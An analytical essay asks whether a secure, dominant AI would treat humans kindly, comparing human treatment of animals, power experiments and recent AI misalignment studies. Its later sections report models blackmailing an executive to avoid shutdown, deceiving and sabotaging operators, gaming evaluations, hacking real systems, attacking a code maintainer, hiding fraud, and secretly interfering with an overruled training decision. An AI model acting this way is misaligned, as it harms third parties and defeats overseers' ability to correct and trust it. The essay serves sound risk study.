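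Whalers moved to a new species as each old one declined, and reduced blue whales to about 4 percent of their original number. Some of the killing served hardly any purpose. Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales and hid a third of them from the international commission that regulated whaling. NOAA Fisheries' *First Estimate of Number of Whales Killed During Industrial Whaling 1900-1999* (2015) notes that the Soviet Union reported catching 11 North Pacific right whales when it had actually caught 762. Soviet crews had production targets to meet, and one scientist wrote that they had killed humpbacks "for little reason other than to say they had killed them". Bostrom's hypothetical paperclip-making AI has the same fault of pursuing a number after it has stopped being worth anything to anyone.

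Commercial whaling mostly stopped after countries agreed in 1982 to a moratorium that took effect in 1986. Messinger and Trembath, in *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice*, give most of the credit to technology. The International Whaling Commission, founded in 1946, had failed for decades to reduce the catch. By 1971, lubricant makers were reporting substitutes that matched sperm oil on price and performance, and the first strong American laws protecting whales followed in 1972 and 1973. They argue that countries were able to ban whaling only once they no longer needed whales.

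Resilience's *Why Oil Didn't Save the Whales* (2020) replies that substitutes for almost every whale product had existed long before the ban. It points to the shortage of whales and to protesters who put small boats between the whales and the harpoons. These explanations are compatible. When whales were scarce and their oil was replaceable, *G* was low, and fairly modest public sympathy was enough to outweigh it. Whales had never posed a threat, so greater human safety can't explain the slaughter or its end.

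### Wolves

Wolves are the best example of the claim. Americans trapped, shot and poisoned them for generations, often for government bounties, and by the mid-twentieth century almost none survived in the lower 48 states outside northern Minnesota. Attitudes softened once wolves were rare. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973, and federal biologists released 66 Canadian wolves in Yellowstone and central Idaho in 1995 and 1996. In the European Union, legal protection has let the population grow to more than 20,000.

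Wolves seldom attacked people. They killed sheep and cattle, which ranchers had brought onto land where wolves already hunted, so the fear of wolves came largely from wanting the land, as fear did on the Australian frontier. People also became secure from wolves by nearly exterminating them. Yellowstone was then safe from wolves for seventy years before anyone brought them back, which was possible only because Canada still had some. If an AI became secure in the same way, it could later bring humans back only if some had survived or it had very good records of them.

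This kindness has also been conditional. As wolves spread, Idaho and Montana opened hunting seasons, and in 2025 the European Union weakened protections for wolves after farmers complained about lost livestock. Nietzsche predicted something like this when he wrote that a community returns to harsh punishment when it is in danger.

### Animals in the way

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, named the *gorilla problem* in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to humans, and gorillas now survive only to the extent that humans allow. Russell asks whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines.

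Both species of gorilla are critically endangered, though hardly anyone wants them to die out. People clear their forests for farms, timber and mines, infect them with human diseases and sometimes shoot them for meat. Most of this harm is a by-product of what people do for other reasons, and gorillas can do nothing to avoid it because it results from where they live.

The same has happened to wild mammals generally. Humans helped to wipe out more than 178 large species before recorded history, and Ritchie (2021) reports that the total weight of wild land mammals has fallen by 85 percent since humans arose. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science, the first global census of this weight (Greenspoon et al., 2023) found about 20 million tonnes of wild land mammals, 40 million of marine mammals and 630 million of livestock. The wild land mammals come to about 6 pounds per human. Our World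 in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) adds that the world's dogs weigh about as much as all wild land mammals combined.

The team's update, *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), found that wild mammals weighed about as much as humans and their domesticated mammals in the 1850s, around 200 million tonnes for each group. The total weight of wild mammals has since fallen by more than half, while that of humans and their animals has grown to about 1,100 million tonnes. The older figures depend on limited data, and the modern ones are disputed. Critics using a different method estimated 55 million tonnes for 158 land species alone. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, answer that this estimate implies unreasonably large populations, with about 85 percent of the weight in ten species. Even if wild land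 mammals did weigh 55 million tonnes, wild mammals would make up only about 8 percent of the weight of all mammals, instead of 5 percent.

Our World in Data points out that humans increased the food supply rather than simply taking over what already existed. Fertiliser, fossil fuels and better crops have roughly quadrupled the total weight of all mammals since 1850. Wild mammals got none of the increase and lost part of what they had before. This should discourage people who hope to share in the abundance that an AI creates. Livestock now occupy more than a quarter of the world's land surface, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*, and their owners gave them that land because the animals were useful.

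### What people pay to protect animals

Humans also protect many animals that cannot threaten them. Protected areas cover about a sixth of the world's land. In a 2020 report, the Paulson Institute and its partners estimated that the world spent between $124 billion and $143 billion on conserving nature in 2019, or about 0.15 percent of its economic output. Nearly all of the species that benefit are harmless, and some, like snow leopards, are of no practical use to the people who pay.

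The recovery of some animal populations shows that a dominant species can notice and stop harm it causes as a by-product, at least when it likes the animals it is harming. Bald eagles declined in the United States partly because the pesticide DDT thinned their eggshells, an effect nobody intended. After the government banned most uses of DDT in 1972, the number of breeding pairs in the lower 48 states rose from a few hundred to more than 70,000. Mountain gorillas have increased from about 250 in the early 1980s to more than 1,000. They have armed guards and vets, and they attract tourists, who pay $1,500 each to spend an hour with them in Rwanda.

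People have also passed laws to protect farm animals. Britain banned cruelty to cattle in 1822, and the European Union outlawed the barest type of hen cage in 2012. In 2018, nearly 63 percent of California's voters approved a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from tightly confined animals, although it would make their food more expensive. The same voters had been freely buying most of these products, so many people seem to care enough to vote for a rule that applies to everyone, even if they don't check labels when they shop.

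The share humans already spend on conserving nature is 1.5 million times the one-billionth share that might be enough for an AI to spare humanity. Animals are still declining because protecting them takes much more than people are willing to give up. The Paulson report estimated that conservation needs $722 billion to $967 billion a year. It also estimated that governments spent at least $274 billion a year on farming, fishing and forestry subsidies that damage nature, about twice what the world spent on conserving it.

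### Whether richer and safer societies are kinder

A supporter of the claim could argue that this treatment of animals is temporary, and that people become gentler as they get richer and safer. The evidence for this varies by kind of animal.

| Animals | What happened as countries grew richer | Did people become safer from them? | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | Farmers kill far more of them | No change | More people can afford meat, and intensive farming has made it cheap |
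| Horses | Numbers collapsed, then partly recovered | No change | Tractors, then affection |
| Large whales | Catches soared, then nearly stopped | No change | Engines, then scarcity, substitutes and protest |
| Wolves | Near extermination, then partial recovery | Yes | Fear for livestock, then sympathy once wolves were rare |
| Wild land mammals | Total weight has fallen by more than half since 1850 | Mostly yes | Farms took their land |

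Humans' greater safety probably helped wolves, and perhaps a few other large predators, but it made little difference to other animals. Measured by the number of animals, the harm has clearly grown, because the increase in chickens far outweighs every other change. Even if one whale mattered as much as a thousand chickens, the entire whale catch of the twentieth century would equal about two weeks of today's chicken slaughter.

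Rich countries can also move the damage abroad. Forests have grown back across much of Europe, while European farmers feed their animals soy from South America. Pasture covers about 70 percent of the deforested land in the Amazon, according to *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships*.

Technology might eventually reduce the harm people do to animals. Ritchie argues that people can now grow enough food on less land, which would leave more for wildlife. Europe already slaughters fewer cows than it used to. But these improvements depend on people wanting less from animals or finding cheaper ways to get what they want, and they would help animals about as much if animals still threatened people.

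### Differences between animals and people under an AI

The most encouraging difference between the two cases is that an AI might spare humanity using less than a billionth of its resources, whereas people would have to change their diets and give up a great deal of farmland to stop harming animals. Cases where people could spare animals with little sacrifice are therefore a better guide to how an AI might behave. Hatcheries kill billions of newly hatched male chicks a year. Machines can now identify male embryos before they hatch, which adds perhaps a cent or two to the price of an egg. Germany and France have banned most of the killing, but most countries still allow it. This suggests that people don't always spare animals even when doing so takes little sacrifice. However, a cent is far more than a billionth of the price of an egg, so the example doesn't settle the dispute over whether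 an AI that cared only slightly about humans would spare them.

An AI would have no appetite for meat, so farm animals are a poor model for its motives. Their treatment still shows how little being harmless protects a victim. Gorillas are closer to the human position, because an AI would be more likely to want the land, energy and matter around people than their bodies.

Humans may also treat animals better than an AI would treat humans because people evolved to care for their own young, and this feeling extends to animals with large eyes, soft fur or expressive faces. It protects some animals much more than others. In *Urges President Trump to Permanently Ban Export of American Horses for Slaughter*, a statement from the office of Congressman Vern Buchanan, 17 members of Congress write that Americans do not see horses as livestock raised for food. Their letter does not defend pigs, which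 are probably no less intelligent. An AI would have no evolved sympathy, though it might learn something similar from human writing, along with the human habit of making exceptions.

People also need other species. Insects pollinate crops, fish provide food, and forests hold soil and water in place. People therefore protect many animals out of self-interest rather than affection. A dominant AI that ran on electricity would not need pollinators or even a breathable atmosphere, so it would lack this reason to protect other species.

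People replaced horses with machines, but they don't yet have a cheap replacement for farm animals. *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter* reports that growing meat from cells in factories, if it became cheap enough, might free up to 99 percent of the land that meat production now uses. Most of the suffering on farms would end, but there would also be far fewer cows. A few might be kept as pets or in sanctuaries. People would be in a similar position once an AI's machines could do everything that people did for it.

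People have an advantage over animals because they can say what they want. A gorilla can't tell humans that it wants its forest back, and humans had to work out for themselves that hens suffer in cages. An AI trained on human language would know what people objected to. But ignorance explains only a small part of how humans treat animals, since most people who buy cheap chicken have at least a rough idea of how the bird lived.

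## Experiments on people given power over others

Slave owners and chicken farmers differed from other people in many ways besides their power, so we can't tell from their conduct what power itself does. An experimenter can assign power at random and compare what people do with it. The stakes are usually a few dollars and most participants are students, but some of these experiments put a person in a position much like that of a secure and dominant AI.

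### Partners who can't refuse

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer divides a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Proposers typically offer about half, and responders rarely accept less than 40 percent. In the *dictator game*, the responder can't reject the offer. The proposer, or dictator, has nothing to fear from the other player and expects no punishment, so *F* and *R* in the inequality are both zero.

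The psychologist Ramzi Suleiman invented a set of games that fall between these two, in which both players still receive a fixed share of what the proposer suggested after a rejection. If the proposer offers 20 out of 100 and the fixed share is 80 percent, a responder who rejects the offer gets 16 instead of 20, and the proposer gets 64 instead of 80. This veto is weak because it does the proposer little damage.

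Güth and Kovács (2000), in *Why do people veto?*, report that Suleiman's proposers were more generous to responders with no veto than to responders with this weak one. Handgraaf and colleagues (2008), in *Less power or powerless?*, similarly found that offers fell as the balance of power shifted towards the person dividing the money, then rose again once the recipient was completely powerless. Their explanation is that people saw a recipient with a little power as an opponent to bargain with, but felt responsible for one with none. An earlier study by van Dijk and Vermunt, summarised in *Developing a sentence level fairness metric using word embeddings*, likewise found that dictators felt a stronger duty to share fairly than proposers in an ultimatum game did.

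Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to Nietzsche's idea that mercy is the privilege of the strongest. The recipients did not anticipate the result. They expected to do better with more power and especially wanted to avoid having none.

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2008 experiment exactly, and similar experiments disagree with it.

| Experiment | Offer to people with no power to resist | Offer to people with a little power | Offer to people with the most power |
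|---|---|---|---|
| Suleiman | 28% | Lower | Higher |
| Güth and Kovács | 12% | 25% | 36% |
| Gordon and Puurtinen | 51% | 52% | 66% |

In Güth and Kovács's experiment with 80 people in Hungary, proposers gave the least to powerless responders. But the responders had their own money, which they could bid for a veto. Proposers may have felt less responsible for someone who could have bought a veto, or who already had some money. If we count that money, powerless responders ended up with about 40 percent of the total.

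Gordon and Puurtinen (2025), in *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With*, put 256 students in Finland into groups of four. In each of 20 rounds, one student divided 100 points and had to give the other three at least 10 each. An equal split would have given each of them 25. In most groups, the other three could spend points on an attempt to wipe out the divider's share, and the experimenters varied how easily such an attempt succeeded.

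Dividers offered more where resistance was easier, and did so as soon as they learned how easy it was, before anyone had resisted. But they were no kinder to people who couldn't resist at all than to people who could hardly resist. People with a little power ended up worse off than those with none because they kept spending points on attempts to resist that nearly always failed. They finished with 14.8 points a round, compared with 16.6 for those who couldn't resist.

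It therefore isn't clear whether people are better off helpless than almost helpless. If they are, a weak deterrent against an AI, such as an unreliable "dead hand" system, might leave them worse off than no deterrent. In all three experiments in the table, people did best when they could do real damage, which nobody could do to a dominant AI.

### When the dictator may also take

People who play the dictator in dictator games are fairly generous on the whole. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled the results of many experiments and found that the average dictator gave away about 28 percent of the money. The recipient was usually an anonymous stranger who could neither threaten the dictator nor repay the favour.

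The standard dictator game is weaker evidence for a benign AI than it seems, because the dictator can refuse to give but can't harm anybody. The game can show whether secure people help, but not whether they would take what somebody else already has.

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) paired students at the University of Maryland. He gave each student $5, and gave one student in each pair, the dictator, another $5. Some dictators could only give money to the other student, while others could also take some of that student's $5.

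| What the dictator could do | Number of dictators | Share who gave something | Average amount given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, after both students had worked for their money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

In the third version, the average dictator took about half of what the other student had. These dictators faced no threat and started with twice as much money as the students they took from, so fear can't explain what they did. The result counts against the claim that security is enough to make the strong benign.

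Many dictators who could take everything left some of it, which List explains as a moral cost of acting selfishly. This cost is part of *C* in the inequality, and the experiment suggests that a large enough gain can outweigh it. Nearly twice as many students took the maximum when it was $5 as when it was $1. If the moral cost was about the same in both versions, it stopped some people from taking $1 who would have taken $5.

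The last version is the most encouraging. Both students first spent half an hour sorting mail for a charity, for which the dictator earned $10 and the other student $5. About two-thirds of dictators then neither gave nor took, and only 13 of the 47 took anything. Most dictators respected the other student's earnings even though nobody would have punished them for taking the money. It is unclear whether an AI would see human property this way. Nobody earned the sunlight that falls on the Earth or the minerals under it, which are what an AI would be most likely to want.

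Other researchers have found the same effect several times. Nicholas Bardsley had already found that giving fell when dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two. In a 2013 experiment by Cappelen and colleagues, the share of dictators who gave something fell from 74 to 34 percent, according to Abraham and Krčál's *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out* (2026). In Abraham and Krčál's own experiment in the Czech Republic, it fell from 64 to 42 percent, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Zhang and Ortmann rechecked Engel's data in 2014 and found that the option to take clearly reduced giving, although Engel's analysis had found no significant effect.

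List thinks people use the list of options to work out what others expect of them, so giving nothing looks mean when every option is a gift but decent when taking is also possible. Abraham and Krčál asked their dictators what they thought the recipients expected, and the average answer was a gift of 25 units when dictators could only give and a loss of 17 when they could take. About a third of dictators chose the most selfish option in each version, so the change came mostly from people who would otherwise have been moderately generous.

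Abraham and Krčál also let some recipients decide whether to enter the game, to make it more like asking for help. When recipients had this choice, the option to take reduced giving by 7 percentage points instead of 22. But the experiment had only 144 dictators, so the difference between the two reductions could easily be due to chance.

A dominant AI could give, take or do nothing, so taking games resemble its position more closely than the standard game does. But they still involve small sums, and the dictators knew that an experimenter would see the results. List observes that people outside the laboratory rarely send anonymous cash to strangers, so the 28 percent figure probably overstates how generous people are.

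### People who feel insecure

Dictators in the dictator game can't lose their position, so these experiments don't show whether people behave worse when their power is at risk. Nathanael Fast and Serena Chen came closer to testing this in *When the Boss Feels Inadequate* (2009). In four studies, power was linked to aggression among people who felt incompetent. The pattern appeared among people with power at work, people who remembered having had power, and people the experimenters put in charge. Boosting participants' self-worth removed the extra aggression.

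This supports the claim, since it suggests that some cruelty by powerful people is defensive and stops when they feel safe. In a 2012 follow-up, Fast and Yeri Cho found that bosses whose competence was in doubt belittled their subordinates, unless the subordinates thanked them. The follow-up tested a related effect and Fast also worked on the original studies, so it is not an independent replication.

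The threat in these studies was to the boss's pride rather than their position. An AI without pride wouldn't become aggressive for this reason, whether or not its power was secure. The bosses also had nothing to gain from the kinds of aggression measured, so the studies don't show how a confident boss would treat a subordinate who owned something valuable.

Feeling powerful may also make people care less. Van Kleef and colleagues (2008), in *Power, distress, and compassion*, had people talk face to face about experiences that had made them suffer. Listeners who felt more powerful felt less distress and less compassion. The researchers measured people's sense of power instead of assigning it, so the explanation may instead be that less compassionate people tend to feel more powerful.

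Testing whether secure power makes people worse requires comparing powerful people with people in an ordinary position, which many experiments don't do. *Low power individuals in social power research* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 399 studies and found that 64 percent compared powerful people only with powerless ones. If the powerful behave more selfishly in such a study, this might be because powerlessness makes people more careful. More than half of these studies nevertheless attributed the difference to high power. Only 17 percent of the 399 included powerful people, powerless people and a control group.

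Another weakness is *priming*, which means using words, memories or images to put people in a certain frame of mind, such as by asking them to remember having power. Many famous priming results disappeared when other laboratories repeated the experiments with more people. One possible reason is that participants guess what the researcher wants and act accordingly. *Power Manipulation Methods and Demand Effects*, an online experiment with 1,632 people, found that participants were more likely to do this when they were primed with power than when they were given real control over resources. The taking games are more trustworthy in this respect because the dictators had real power over real money.

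In *Attachment, Caregiving, and Altruism* (2005), Mario Mikulincer and colleagues primed participants with reminders of someone who made them feel loved and safe, sometimes flashing that person's name too briefly for them to notice. In one experiment, participants then watched a woman go through a series of increasingly unpleasant tasks and could offer to take her place. Those who had received the reminder felt more compassion and were more willing to help. The five experiments, run in both Israel and the United States, gave consistent results. This is stronger evidence than a single study, but the same researchers ran the experiments in both countries, and priming with flashed words is among the kinds that most need independent replication.

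Even if the effect is real, it came from participants feeling that somebody cared about them and would help if they were in trouble, whereas a dominant AI would be secure because it didn't need anybody. The psychological theory behind the experiments also assumes that people have an inborn tendency to care for others, which fear for themselves can suppress. Removing the fear can't create that tendency in an agent that doesn't have it.

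In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used surveys from dozens of countries to argue that people who can take their survival for granted value freedom and self-expression more and become more tolerant of minorities, such as gay people. Later rounds of the surveys have shown the same broad pattern. In 2006, Inglehart and two other colleagues reported that people in Iraq, where daily life had become extremely dangerous, were more hostile to foreigners than people in any other country with comparable data.

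Rich countries also have more schooling and more democracy, and no experiment can assign wealth to countries, so security may not be the only cause of their tolerance. This kind of tolerance also requires very little sacrifice, since someone who stops minding a gay neighbour doesn't have to give up any land or money. The surveys are reasonable evidence that security reduces harm done from fear, which hardly anyone disputes. They are much weaker evidence about harm done for gain, and people in many of these rich, tolerant countries eat far more animals than people in poor ones.

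### Whether an AI would want to dominate, or to be kind

The participants in these experiments were human, and an AI might not share their feelings. Pinker thinks this difference should reassure us. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argues that human intelligence comes with a wish to beat rivals and accumulate resources because it evolved through competition. He sees intelligence itself as only the ability to find means to an end, which an engineer can build without those wishes. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue similarly in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that AI never had to survive natural selection, so it has no survival instinct and none of the urge to dominate that grows out of one.

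Intelligence probably doesn't automatically produce an appetite for dominance, but the same argument applies to sympathy. If an AI lacks the feelings that make people cruel because it didn't evolve, it should also lack the feelings that make them kind, since humans evolved those to look after helpless children and to depend on one another in small groups.

An AI that felt neither guilt nor pleasure in dominating could treat the weak worse than a person would. Suppose a man could take goods from a weaker neighbour. The goods are worth 2 to him and the pleasure of dominating is worth 1, but taking them requires 1 unit of effort and would leave him with 3 units of guilt. The drawbacks total 4 and the benefits only 3, so he leaves his neighbour alone. An AI with neither feeling would weigh 2 units of goods against 1 unit of effort and take them, leaving the neighbour worse off even though the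 AI isn't cruel.

The reply to Pinker and LeCun is also stronger than it first appears, because practical reasons could replace an urge to dominate more reliably than they could replace sympathy. An AI without an urge to dominate could still seek power because power was useful, as Omohundro's chess-playing robot would. An AI without sympathy could behave well because good behaviour was useful, but only while people could reward or punish it. Once it was dominant, it would still have a practical reason to gather resources but might have none to be kind.

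Human fairness may have developed partly out of fear. Gordon and Puurtinen describe research on small societies without a state, where people try to stop anyone from dominating the group. They ridicule those who boast, give orders or refuse to share, and if this fails they may drive the offender out or resort to violence. If people's sense of fairness developed in groups like these, it did so where no individual was strong enough to ignore everyone else. An AI that had always been stronger than everyone around it would not have developed under that constraint.

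Today's leading AIs, however, learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they could pick up human attitudes without evolving them. To predict what people write, an AI would have to learn how both tyrants and nurses think. Training could therefore give it some form of sympathy, some form of the urge to dominate, or both. LeCun's argument that AI has no evolutionary history doesn't rule out an urge to dominate, nor does the reply about sympathy rule out sympathy.

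Later training, in which developers reward some kinds of behaviour and discourage others, largely determines which human tendencies an AI acts on. Unlike evolution, developers can reward kindness deliberately. An AI may also learn better behaviour from human writing than it would from human conduct, because people praise generosity more reliably than they practise it. An AI that acted on what people say about fairness would be safer than one that behaved like the students in List's experiments.

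But in the first version of List's game, the students could only give, and 71 percent of them did. An AI that learned to behave like them would look generous in any test where it could only give. When a language model plays a dictator game, it shares imaginary dollars with a stranger, so it has no real opportunity to take anything.

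## Tests and incidents involving current AI systems

No test has observed a secure and dominant AI, because people can retrain, replace or switch off every model that researchers have tested. Tests can show only what leads current models to do harm, which matters because a much stronger AI might have the same motives. The most useful tests threaten a model in some runs but not in others. If the model does as much harm when it isn't threatened, the threat can't explain the harm.

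### Models facing replacement

The best-known test of the fear motive is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The experimenters gave each model a goal and access to a fictional company's email. They varied whether the company planned to replace the model and whether the model's goal conflicted with the company's. In one version, the model's goal was to serve American interests, and the emails showed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown.

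*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the reasoning of a model that chose blackmail. The model called blackmail an "ethical gray area" but concluded that it had to act, because it could no longer serve American interests after a shutdown. Omohundro expected a chess-playing robot to resist being unplugged for the same reason.

The models' goals don't fully explain the blackmail, because models also resorted to it when their replacement would have had identical goals. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) argues that they were protecting themselves. On this account, a model normally handles threats by pleasing people, and tries to control them when pleasing them can't prevent a shutdown. The paper also cites a 2025 experiment by Gomez in which two models coerced people without facing a goal conflict or an imminent threat.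 That behavior is harder to attribute to fear.

If models do obey people mainly to appease them, a secure model would no longer need to blackmail or please anyone. *F* and *R* in the inequality would fall together, and the model's behaviour would depend on what it could gain and how much it cared about people.

### Misconduct with and without a threat

*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in 35 fictional office jobs. Each model had a few routine tasks, such as answering emails and drafting documents. It could also encounter a threat, such as a scheduled shutdown or the loss of its data access, and an opening for misconduct, such as a chance to deceive its operators or sabotage their work. The five kinds of threat correspond to the five useful means on Bostrom's list. Zhang and colleagues then removed the threat, the opening or both. The table shows how often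 each model misbehaved, with a simple average in the last row.

| Model | Threat and opening | Opening only | Threat only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% | 34.5% | 34.9% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 35.1% | 14.1% | 0.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3% | 31.2% | 9.5% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.1% | 18.4% | 6.7% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18.5% | 20.2% | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3% | 18.1% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
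| GPT-5.4 | 12.5% | 8.9% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.0% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Average | 24.3% | 17.2% | 8.0% | 0.5% |

Removing the threat but leaving the opportunity for misconduct lowered the average misconduct rate from 24.3 to 17.2 percent, so about 70 percent of the misconduct remained. Without the threat, Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved a little over half as often and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a quarter as often, but Grok 4.20 hardly improved and the two smallest GPT models got slightly worse.

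Models almost never misbehaved when they had neither a threat nor an opening. This offers limited reassurance about a dominant AI, which would have openings everywhere. Its position would be closest to the "opening only" column, where models misbehaved in anywhere from almost none to more than a third of runs. That range suggests that a model's training affects its behavior more than being safe from threats does.

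The misconduct in these tests includes acts such as gaming an evaluation, which is far less serious than killing someone. The judge was another AI model, which mostly agreed with a human expert but often misclassified neutral phrases as malicious. Some models also misbehaved without fully understanding the situation, so some of what looks like greed may be carelessness. Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in more than half of the runs that included both a threat and an opportunity, but showed full awareness of the situation in only 30 percent of its responses.

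*SchemeArena* (2026), which varied goals and pressure separately, also found that an explicit long-term goal was the main driver of scheming.

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, examined how one older model, Qwen2.5-32B, weighs a goal against a harm. They combined 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 choices, and in each one the model could keep its goal only by doing the harm. They first had it compare the goals with each other, to score their importance, and then the harms, to score their severity. These scores went into a simple formula:

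log-odds of choosing harm = *a* + *b* × importance − *c* × severity

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of choosing harm and the chance of refusing, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to the model's choices. The formula explained about 56 percent of the variation in the choices that Jaipersaud and Creager did not use to fit it. When they let the model act, it did the harm nearly every time in 135 of the 252 cases.

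The model seems to have traded off the value of its goal against concern about the harm, roughly as the inequality describes, whereas Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank for any sum. But the model stood to lose its goal in every case, so the experiment can't show whether it acted out of fear or for gain.

### Harm in the course of a task

Models that were under no threat have also harmed outsiders. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet.

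Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did. It blamed recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that the systems around it were real.

The three models Anthropic studied in depth differed in how they responded to this evidence. One kept saying that it was in a simulation. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that it wasn't, the model admitted more readily that it might be doing real harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but carried on in most replays. The third knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. It was much less likely to continue when researchers added clues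 that nobody had authorised the attack.

These models were trying to get information they thought their targets held, and they made little effort to find out who else would suffer. They were acting for gain rather than out of fear, so making the models safer from threats would not have helped the victims. But the models had instructions to attack something as part of the exercises, so the incidents don't show that they would attack people on their own initiative. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

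In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also mentions a business simulation in which Claude Fable 5 talked itself into fixing prices, which a company can do without fearing its customers. The model had earlier described price-fixing as unethical.

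Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe an incident that occurred outside testing. An autonomous AI agent submitted code to a software project, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. He had blocked the agent's goal but had not threatened to shut the agent down.

Lynch and colleagues also used simulations to look for new failures. In one, GPT-5.5 helped the founder of a failing company send its investors a figure that left out a suspicious payment to himself, and then removed the payment from a company file. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board's minutes. In other runs of the same scenario, the model reported him to a lawyer and warned the investors. The first kind of harm, helping the founder hide the payment, comes from obeying a bad person. It would be less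 of a worry with a dominant AI because nobody could give it orders.

Another simulation tested whether models would respect a decision they disliked. A team planned to train a model in a way that might stop it from saying it withdrew its consent. The AI agent running the work had objected, and the team had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times secretly. The other eleven models were almost always open about interfering, though some interfered in at least half their runs.

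These agents were trying to protect another AI, so they weren't acting out of fear or greed. They are a little like Ridge's space travellers, who rescued people against their will. A dominant AI could act on such concern without asking anybody, and it might care more about other AIs than about humans. But Lynch and colleagues adapted their scenarios to bring out failures in particular models, so we can't tell from the counts how common such behaviour is.

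### Weaker parties in games and surveys

In a dictator game the other player has no power, so the game can test how a model treats the weak. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) gave language models the same instructions that people had received in earlier experiments, and notes that small changes in wording can significantly affect models' decisions. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how models divide $100 when the instructions differ by a single word, "generous" or "selfish". In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models divided sums of $5 to $15. Models that reasoned before answering gave more when the experimenters had made them "sad", while the effect on other models was weaker and less consistent.

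A disposition that depends on mood and wording is weak evidence of how a much stronger AI would treat people. The dollars are also imaginary, so *G* in the inequality is close to zero, but the claim is in doubt only when *G* is large.

Tests about animals have a similar weakness. AnimalHarmBench, for example, grades whether a model's written answers would make harm to animals more or less likely. A model can do well by writing what a considerate person would write. Many people who voted against cages for hens had been buying eggs from caged hens, and a model may likewise approve of kindness in writing without practising it.

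Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure values more directly in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They had models choose between pairs of outcomes and used the choices to calculate how much each model valued each outcome. They reported cases in which models valued themselves above humans. A dominant AI with these values would have a reason to put its own interests first, even if it were secure.

The main criticism of this method is that the choices may depend on how the question is presented rather than on stable values. Jaipersaud and Creager used the same kind of paired comparison to score goals and harms, and they also found that their model was much less willing to do harm when the choice was set inside a fictional story. By their fitted line, if the model had a 99 percent chance of choosing harm when the question was only a few lines long, putting the same question in a story would lower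 that chance to about 8 percent.

The rate of harmful actions also depended on how the model had to answer. It was 48 percent when the model described its next action in a sentence and 74 percent when it had to issue a command to a software tool. A survey that only asks a model to describe what it would do could therefore make the model look safer than it is.

Forced choices still provide some evidence. The story changed the ranking of the 94 choices that Jaipersaud and Creager tested this way much less than it changed the chance of harm. In a very simple set-up, where the model first chose and then acted, it followed through on a harmful choice about 98 percent of the time. Surveys like Mazeika and colleagues' may therefore be a fair guide to what a model cares about most, but a poor guide to how often it would act on it.

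### Whether trained kindness would last

Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved on the blackmail test or two similar ones. To learn which kinds of training had worked, they further trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, in different ways. The table shows how often each resulting version blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime, averaged over the three tests. A token is a word or part of a word.

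| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of harmful acts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises users about their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

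The last result is the most hopeful, because the model behaved better when it faced temptation itself, even though the AI in those conversations only advised users who were facing it. The quality of the advice mattered. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate rose to 19 percent.

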